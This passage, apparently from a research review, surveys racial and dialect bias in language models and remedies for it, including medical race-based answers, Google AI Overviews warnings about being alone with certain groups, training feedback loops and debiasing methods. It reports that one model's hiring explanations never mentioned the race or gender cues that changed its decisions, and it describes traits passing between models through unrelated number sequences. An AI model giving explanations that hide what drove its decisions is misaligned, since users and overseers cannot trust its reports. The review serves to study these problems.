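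The multiplier could delay treatment. US patients can start building up time on the kidney transplant waiting list when their estimate is 20 or lower. A result of 18 qualifies, but multiplying it by 1.159 gives 20.9, so a Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex would have had to get sicker before qualifying. In 2021, US kidney specialists recommended a formula that leaves out race.

Two years later, *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested four chatbots on this and other discredited ideas. All four gave some race-based answers. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both made false claims about Black people's muscle mass and creatinine (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI and Google responded that they had been working to reduce bias, and Google advised people not to rely on Bard, its chatbot at the time, for medical advice.

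Those models are now outdated, but the likely cause still applies. Decades of textbooks and articles contain the old claims, while the corrections are recent, and a model trained to predict its corpus is more likely to produce the claims that appear there most often. Outsiders couldn't inspect the corpora, so this is an inference, but it is fairly safe because a claim linking race, muscle and creatinine is too specific to come from general prejudice.

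*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. Each case appeared in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient, including one with no description. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations more often for patients with some labels, including Black, unhoused and LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients labeled as high-income.

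The symptoms were the same in every version, so the models were responding to the label, and outdated medical facts alone can't explain the differences. The models didn't simply offer less care to disadvantaged groups, but unnecessary care, such as an unneeded invasive procedure or a psychiatric referral for someone with chest pain, is also harmful. The study doesn't show how the same models would respond to a patient who described the symptoms in AAE.

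An audit that checks only one step of a chatbot's answer can miss bias in another. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude, 2025) tested four models on ten psychiatric cases with the patient's race stated, implied or left out. The diagnoses barely changed, but the models often proposed worse treatments when the case indicated that the patient was African American. Ten cases are too few to estimate how common this is.

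The two problems can also combine. A chatbot may state the current kidney formula correctly when asked and still apply the old multiplier when a note says that the patient is Black. A general question about the formula would reveal only errors in what the model has learned, while giving it two notes that differ only in the patient's race label would reveal the combined error as well. Deleting the label would help less than it seems, because Hu and colleagues found that models can infer a patient's race from other hints in the text.

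### Google's warnings about being alone with someone

In August 2026, a Reddit user noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, gave safety warnings to people who said they were alone with a member of certain groups. Tangermann and Christian (2026) repeated the searches in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist “Advice” About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, an article for the news site Futurism. For "I'm alone with an African", the summary advised users to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call emergency services if they felt unsafe. For "an Indian", it also advised them to leave the area or call for help. When a search named a Briton, the summary suggested making tea, according to Hajdari (2026) in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*.

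A French comedian posted a video comparing Google's answers about an Italian and an Algerian. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* (Saliou, 2026) quotes both. For the Italian, Google recommended enjoying the Italian charm while listening to one's intuition if one felt unsafe. For the Algerian, it gave the number for the police. Both answers mentioned safety, but only the one about the Algerian implied a possible emergency.

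Other results don't fit a simple racial pattern. The search about a Haitian got a neutral reply that nationality made no difference. Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) notes that a search about someone from Virginia Beach got the warning even after Google had changed the answers for nationalities. In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, Mitra (2026) got the warning for a Muslim but nothing similar for a Christian or a Hindu, although other users reported warnings for other religions.

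Google agreed publicly that these results weren't what they should be. In the same statement, quoted in Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*, it said that results can vary a lot between searches and that the warnings "aren't unique to any one group". According to Shopifreaks, Google also told Futurism that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. By August 26, the same searches produced generic replies or requests for more context.

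Such a flag is plausible. Google's *Comment L’IA protège notre moteur de recherche* describes how the company uses machine learning to recognize searches by people in crisis and show them helplines. But the harmless searches contained "alone" too, so unless the differences were due to chance, something in the system also reacted to the name of the group.

Google hasn't said publicly what caused the flag in the August case, so the three explanations here are guesses. The flag might come from a classifier in which "alone" adds to the score and "African" pushes it over the threshold. The model that writes the summary might associate some groups with danger. The search might also have retrieved more alarming pages for some groups. Google gave this last explanation for a different case in July, when AI Overviews answered differently depending on whether a user wanted only a white doctor or only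 a Black one. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the response was "picking up particular web pages".

Saliou provides some evidence for the second one. She tried similar prompts on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, and all three were more favorable to the Western nationalities she tested than to several African ones. All three also described Roma people as dangerous. ChatGPT and Claude don't run on Google's safety flags, so the stereotype probably exists in language models themselves. However, the comparison is loose because, as Hajdari notes, those two chatbots answered only when the statement was rephrased as a direct question.

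Chance is hard to rule out from screenshots alone. Mitra, who researches information retrieval, suspects that answers differ by location, time and user, and that Google may pick randomly among likely responses. In tests described in Common Sense Media's *Google’s AI Search is failing kids*, AI Overviews gave materially different answers to the same history question 43% of the time. People also share alarming screenshots more readily than dull ones. The reports are consistent enough to show a real problem, but they can't show how often each group drew a warning. Measuring that would have required repeating every search many times under the same conditions, before Google changed the answers.

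The change may not have fixed the cause. Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported in October that the advice again depended on nationality: relax with a Belarusian, but look for the police with an Avar, a member of a people from the Caucasus. This is weak evidence, because it is a single news report from an outlet that receives Russian state funding.

### When models make the data for later models

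Biased output can also become training data. Developers now use language models to label text, choose between replies and write example answers. Törnberg warns that such labels carry the models' stereotypes. A toxicity filter trained on a model's labels would inherit its misreadings of AAE and then help determine which text the next model is trained on.

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) simulated this process by training a series of models, each partly on the output of the one before, so that each model learned some of the previous model's mistakes as correct answers. Accuracy and fairness could both decline, and minority groups could shrink in the data, even when the original dataset was unbiased. The experiments used images, such as digits and faces, so they show that the loop can happen but not how strong it is in chatbots.

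A simple formula shows what the loop could do to a dialect feature. Let h be how often people use the feature, m the share of model-written text in each new corpus, and r the factor by which a model changes the rate it learned. Then:

rate in the next corpus = (1 − m) × h + m × r × rate in the current corpus

Speakers used habitual "be" 29.7 times per 10,000 sentences in the interviews that Dunlap and McCoy studied. Suppose each model uses it half as often as its training text does (r = 0.5), a milder drop than they measured. If each model learned only from the previous model's text, the rate would fall to 3.7 after three generations. If half of every corpus still came from people, the rate would settle at 19.8, which is still a serious loss.

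Overused features would become more common instead. With r = 3, as for Gemma's "ain't", and half the text from people, the rate would double from 85 to 170 in the next corpus, reach 298 in the one after, and keep rising until something else stopped it. AAE in the corpus would become a caricature, losing some of its grammar while other features were exaggerated. The weak point of this example is the assumption that r stays constant. Dunlap and McCoy measured how models wrote in response to certain prompts, not how much they distort their training text, and a later model might reproduce that text more faithfully.

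Fresh human text does seem to protect average quality. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data. This is less reassuring about small groups, which barely affect the average.

More recent work suggests that checking model-written text for visible bias may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also began to prefer owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. The researchers didn't test racial bias, but companies often train new models on the output of closely related ones, so a dialect stereotype might pass between them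 in text that never mentions race.

Search creates a faster loop, because it can feed chatbot output back into later answers without new training. According to Islam Channel, Google's corrected answer about being alone with a Muslim referred to the controversy over AI Overviews, presumably because the system had retrieved reports about its earlier mistakes. The loop may have helped in that case, but it could just as easily bring back a stereotype that a chatbot wrote and someone posted online. When Common Sense Media checked 2,100 citations in AI Overviews, 29% led to sites such as Reddit, Facebook and YouTube, where anyone can post.

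## What reduces the bias, and at what cost

Developers can try to reduce bias by changing the training text, the training objective, the finished model, or the text given to the model during use. Most remedies researchers have tested reduce one kind of bias and leave others unchanged, and several make something else worse.

### Adding African American English to the training text

The most direct remedy is to put more African American English (AAE) in the corpus. In the Rolf scaling model, raising a small group's share of the data can help that group more than enlarging the whole corpus does. But raising AAE from 0.1% to 1% of a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, the size used for Olmo 3, would take about 53 billion more tokens. The 272 CORAAL interviews mentioned earlier would supply about 1.6 million, assuming four characters per token. A developer could upweight the interviews by repeating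 them in training, but it would take more than 30,000 repetitions to make up the difference. The model would probably memorize what those speakers said without learning how anyone else uses the dialect.

Social media has far more text, but the people who wrote it may not have agreed to this use. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* uses tweets from TwitterAAE, a collection in which AAE is identified partly by inferring account holders' race from their location, something people who post in public haven't necessarily agreed to. The researchers removed usernames and links, but searching for a tweet's exact words can still lead to its writer. The collection is also restricted to noncommercial academic use, so a company couldn't simply train a chatbot on it.

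Paying AAE speakers to write new text avoids most of these difficulties, but it is slow. The 13 speakers hired for ReDial produced 1,216 problems.

### Reading a dialect and writing it

A small amount of text can have more effect if the model is trained on it after pretraining. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) further trained three open models on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, which samples speech and writing from many countries. They then finetuned the models on ordinary example answers.

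The project tested comprehension of AAE, although it didn't target the dialect. GLUE is a set of language tasks in Standard American English (SAE), and VALUE uses grammar rules to convert such tasks into AAE. The table shows the scores before and after both steps.

| Model | SAE tasks | AAE tasks | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 → 64.0 | 56.1 → 65.6 | 12.3 → −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 → 49.3 | 43.2 → 43.8 | 9.7 → 5.5 |
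| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 → 50.8 | 52.8 → 43.7 | 10.0 → 7.1 |

The gap narrowed in all three models, but only Qwen got much better at AAE. Gemma's gap narrowed because it got worse at both dialects and lost more in SAE, so the original model would have served speakers of both dialects better. Qwen ended up scoring higher on the AAE tasks than on the SAE tasks, which suggests that the two sets of tasks aren't perfectly matched.

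Painter and colleagues also trained versions of the model to write Australian, Indian or Northern British English. They trained some of these with a reward based 80% on how many dialect features a classifier detected in the replies and 20% on keeping the meaning.

One reinforcement learning method, GRPO, raised the feature count most in all three model families. But when annotators familiar with each variety compared replies from the Llama versions, they most often chose another method's replies as the most dialectal. An AI judge ranked GRPO last for all three varieties. Each variety had only two annotators, and they often disagreed, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

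One Qwen version misused the Northern British "me" in an otherwise formal sentence, writing of making decisions that "align with me core values". To understand "me parcel", a model only has to interpret it as "my parcel". To write the dialect well, it has to use "me" when a speaker would and as often, and a count of features measures neither. Preference training also changed how the models wrote while barely affecting most comprehension scores, so a good score on AAE questions wouldn't show that a model can write AAE. A reward for habitual "be" could easily produce the kind of caricature that Dunlap and McCoy found.

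### Training for the group with the highest error

Another option is to change what training minimizes. Ordinary training lowers the average error, while *group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) lowers the error of whichever group has the highest. *CTC-DRO* (2025), which applies the idea to speech recognition in different languages, gives the standard form. With L₁, L₂ and so on as the group errors, training looks for the model that minimizes

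max(L₁, L₂, …)

The program gives each group a weight. It alternates between raising the weights of groups with high error and adjusting the model to lower the weighted total error. A group on which the model does badly therefore counts for more in the next step, however small it is.

In the earlier example with a single number, ordinary training produced the majority's number, −1. Group DRO would produce 0, which halves the minority's error but makes the average error five times as high. This trade-off is smaller when a model can distinguish the groups, as it usually can once a text shows its dialect.

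Group DRO also works badly if one group's text is harder to predict for reasons that training can't change. Suppose varied spelling keeps the loss on AAE tweets from falling below 3.5, while the loss on SAE tweets can fall to 2.5. Once the AAE loss reaches 3.5, the largest group loss is the same whether the SAE loss is 2.5 or 3.4. Training then does nothing to keep the SAE loss low, so SAE users could get a worse model while AAE users gain nothing.

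Finally, the program needs a group label for each text. *RobustDebias* (2026) sorts sentences by their content, so a sentence with religious terms goes into a religion group. AAE is harder to sort because the main classifier for it confuses the dialect with search terms and rappers' names. There seems to be no published test of group DRO on AAE in a current chatbot, so its benefit there is still theoretical.

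### How the steering study measured the preference for SAE

Developers can also change a finished model's hidden states while it runs. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested this after auditing the six open models from its sentiment test on the same 17,479 translated tweets. Three AAE speakers on the research team checked 2,000 of the translations. All three gave the same answer about whether the translation kept the meaning in 91.3% of cases, though this doesn't show how many translations were right.

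The audit split each tweet and its translation into an opening and a continuation. It then scored the model's preference for SAE:

score = ln [P(SAE continuation) / P(AAE continuation)] after the SAE opening + the same quantity after the AAE opening

A model that favored the matching dialect equally strongly in both cases would score 0. The six models scored from about 35 for Llama-3.1-70B to 89 for Gemma 3 27B.

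The researchers then sorted the tweets by the AAE features they contained. Tweets with negative concord and similar sentence-level features ("ain't nobody") had the highest scores in every model. Tweets with features placed before the verb, as in "she done finished", came next. Habitual "be" and nonstandard auxiliaries such as "finna" had smaller effects.

This makes negative concord the strongest trigger in the audit, but it doesn't prove that negative concord causes the preference. The researchers compared different tweets instead of adding or removing the feature in the same tweet. The scores are also so large that they must be sums of differences over many tokens, so a feature would look stronger if it tends to appear in longer tweets or changes more words.

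A second test, in which models chose between the two continuations, is less reliable. After an AAE opening, Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation 40.1% of the time with the main way of splitting the tweets, but 60.1% when the researchers cut them in the middle. They attribute the change to repeated or missing words where the mismatched halves met. The first test's score hardly changed, so it is better evidence that the models favor SAE.

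### Adding a dialect direction

To find a direction for AAE, the researchers ran 7,000 matched openings through each model and subtracted the hidden state after the SAE version from the one after the AAE version. They averaged these differences and scaled the result to a length of 1, which gave a direction v for each layer. As the model runs, the method changes the hidden state h at every token:

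h′ = h + βwv

Here β sets the overall strength of the push, and w is the layer's share of it. The method changes only four layers. To choose them, the researchers added random noise to the AAE words in a text, restored the original hidden state in one layer at a time, and looked for the layers where this best recovered the preference for AAE.

The table shows results on 2,000 pairs that the researchers had set aside for testing.

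| Model | Chose AAE after an AAE opening | Same sentiment label in both dialects | Perplexity on SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% → 58.3% | 74% → 86% | 26.7 → 27.9 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 32.6% → 56.9% | 73% → 77% | 20.6 → 24.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% → 50.1% | 79% → 86% | 23.3 → 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 43.8% → 66.2% | 55% → 63% | 28.1 → 28.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42.9% → 61.0% | 80% → 85% | 56.3 → 56.6 |
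| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% → 65.4% | 51% → 65% | 15.5 → 15.7 |

Steering raised the share of AAE choices by 18 to 24 percentage points. Finetuning a small add-on to the model (LoRA) raised it by 6 to 12 points, and showing the model four examples in the prompt raised it by 5 to 10. Steering four random layers rather than the selected ones gave only about 30% to 70% of the improvement in the preference score, depending on the model.

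The speakers on the team also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE openings without knowing which was which. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the unsteered one 10% of the time. They flagged 5% of the steered continuations as exaggerated, compared with 35% of the unsteered ones. This comparison is the best evidence that steering improves the writing, because it doesn't depend on how the tweets were split.

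Steering mainly worsened the models' performance on SAE. Perplexity on SAE rose by 19% in Phi-3 and by less than 5% in the other models. Stronger steering did more damage. At the highest setting, Phi-4 chose the SAE continuation after an SAE opening 68% of the time, down from 89%. At the chosen settings, scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed by at most 2.5 points, which could be due to chance in tests of 500 and 200 questions.

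Steering suits a chatbot that continues or edits a user's own text. It's less clearly useful for ordinary replies, since the AAE speakers in the study by Finch and colleagues preferred chatbots that answered in SAE. The tests also didn't measure whether steering helps a model answer questions in AAE correctly or judge the writer fairly. Steering could even make those judgments worse, because it makes every hidden state more like one that follows AAE text. If a model associates AAE with "lazy", that association might get stronger.

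### Removing race from hiring decisions

In hiring, the model should ignore the race cue instead of matching it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) compares editing the model's hidden states with telling it not to discriminate. The models in the study decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in the name.

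Warnings against discrimination worked well in a simple test by Karvonen and Marks. With four different versions, the gap between Black and white candidates was close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Across the realistic tests, gaps by race or gender were as large as 12 points.

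All the racial gaps favored Black candidates over white ones. This resembles the name-based overcorrection in Törnberg's tests, but the gaps were much larger. Meta praised diversity in the description of its culture, but deleting those phrases made little difference.

The models' explanations wouldn't have revealed the problem to an employer either. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the race or gender cue changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

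To edit the hidden states, Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's states for Black candidates and for white candidates in a separate set of invented cases. The difference between the averages gives a direction for race, u, scaled to a length of 1. The method then moves every hidden state v to the midpoint between the groups, b, along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If the averages along this direction are 3 for white candidates and 1 for Black candidates, every hidden state gets the value 2. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer and token.

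This cut the gaps in four open models to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only cue was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college, even though the direction came from other cues. Scores on MMLU exam questions fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. In tests where the models had shown no bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

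A similar method didn't transfer as well in an earlier study. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) learned how a Gemma model represented race in college admissions and used this to edit its hiring decisions. The edit reduced Gemma's bias by 63%, but a Llama 3.2 model showed no meaningful improvement. These models were much smaller than those in the later study, which may explain the weaker results. An employer would still need to test the edit on its own model and task.

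Neither study tested AAE. Models may give lower scores to applicants who write in AAE because they associate the dialect with informality or low status, and removing a direction learned from names could leave that penalty in place. An applicant with a Black name who writes in AAE might then lose the small advantage from the name but still have the larger disadvantage from the dialect.

### Translating AAE first

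Developers who can't change a model can still change its input, for example by translating AAE into SAE. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues, 2025) uses two AI agents to answer questions about websites' privacy policies. One agent interprets the user's dialect and the other answers from the policy. The first then checks whether the answer fits what the user meant, and the second revises it.

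The system was more accurate than the single models in the study and had smaller gaps between dialects. With DeepSeek-R1, its scores on six varieties ranged only from 0.566 to 0.583. The dialect questions were easy to translate, though, because Multi-VALUE had made them from SAE questions using known grammar rules. The first agent mostly had to undo those rules, but real messages also contain phrases that the rules don't cover.

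The steering study objects that translation erases the dialect without reducing the model's bias against it. Klisura and colleagues argue that checking the answers keeps the dialect's nuances.

Who is right depends on the task. A shopper who asks whether a jacket is machine washable loses nothing if the chatbot reads the question in SAE. But if a lawyer asks for a summary of a witness statement that says "he be at the store", translating it as "he is at the store" would lose the habitual meaning, that he is regularly there. Someone who wants help editing a poem or a message to a cousin would also lose their original wording. A safer design would give the chatbot both versions and use the translation only to interpret the message.

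Translation could also hide the writer's dialect from a model that would otherwise be biased by it. That would help a job applicant, but it wouldn't reduce bias triggered by a name or a stated race.

Asking the model to reason step by step leaves the user's wording unchanged. In tests by Lin and colleagues, this narrowed the gap for GPT-4o but not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it isn't a general solution. Longer reasoning also makes each answer slower and more expensive.

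### When race matters to the answer

Instructing a chatbot to ignore race is right for most hiring decisions but wrong for some questions about law, history and culture, where race should affect the answer. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clothing store that bans headwear. The store can refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but US law generally requires it to accommodate a hijab, so a chatbot that treats the two alike gives bad legal advice.

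Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions about race, religion, gender and other group differences. The correct answer treats two groups differently in half of the questions and the same in the other half. They tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 95% on older fairness tests but rarely reached 75% on the new measures. The older tests couldn't reveal this weakness, since a model could pass 32 of the 37 that the researchers reviewed by ignoring group differences.

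Instructions to be unbiased generally made the models worse at recognizing real differences. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation could then answer that neither men nor women were.

A newer model has the same problem. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on two sets of these questions. One set asked whether Black or white Americans needed more help to enter an occupation, and the other asked about cultural appropriation, such as who should avoid wearing a Lakota war bonnet to a costume party. After the model answered, the researchers asked again and told it to make sure the answer was unbiased and didn't rely on stereotypes.

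They also tried a two-step method in which the model first decides whether group membership matters and then answers. The table shows the share of correct answers. The "same treatment" figures are calculated from the overall accuracy.

| Condition | Occupations, different treatment | Occupations, same treatment | Culture, different treatment | Culture, same treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 77% | 44% | 40% | 96% |
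| Told to be unbiased | 5% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Two-step method | 90% | 14% | 56% | 65% |

The instruction made the model treat the groups the same almost every time, whatever the question. Part of the drop in the two "different treatment" scores may come from asking the model twice. Repeating a question without the instruction seems to have lowered the scores to about 63% and 28%, although the study's tables label that condition inconsistently.

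The two-step method caused the opposite error, leading the model to recommend special help for one group in most of the occupations where the benchmark called for none. When the researchers supplied the correct decision about whether group membership mattered, overall accuracy on the occupation questions rose from 52% to 86%. The model could mostly apply the right principle when given one, but it couldn't identify which principle a question required.

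Some of these "correct" answers are also disputed. Whether an underrepresented group should get extra help is a political question, and Wang and colleagues say users may reject the values behind that part of the test. The legal questions are better evidence because their answers don't depend on the test.

Editing the hidden states could cause similar errors. A model with no usable information about race might struggle with discrimination law, and Karvonen and Marks tested general knowledge but not questions where race matters. An employer could limit the edit to résumé screening. A general chatbot can't easily do that, because the same user may ask for a hiring recommendation and then for legal advice.

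### Comparing the remedies

These results come from different models and tasks, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable.

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dialect text after pretraining (Painter and colleagues) | Gap on AAE tasks narrowed by 3 to 14 points | SAE scores fell by 4 to 12 points | Unnatural writing in the dialect; stereotypes not tested |
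| Group DRO | Lowers the highest group error in theory | Can raise the average error | Wrong labels and text that is hard to predict |
| Steering toward AAE | AAE continuations chosen 18 to 24 points more often | Perplexity on SAE rose by up to 19% | Accuracy and judgments of the writer not tested |
| Removing the race direction (Karvonen and Marks) | Hiring gaps fell below 2.5 points | Exam scores fell by up to 3.7 points | Penalty for dialect not tested |
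| Instructions not to discriminate | Almost no hiring gap in simple tests | Real group differences ignored | Gaps of up to 12 points in realistic tests |
| Translation into SAE (Klisura and colleagues) | Smaller gaps between dialects | User's wording lost; an extra model to run | Bias triggered by names or stated race |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Lin and colleagues) | GPT-4o's gap fell from 11.6 to 4.2 points | Slower, more expensive answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap |

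Combining remedies can create new problems. If a developer translated every message into SAE and also steered the model toward AAE, the chatbot would remove the user's dialect from the message and then reply in an imitation of it.
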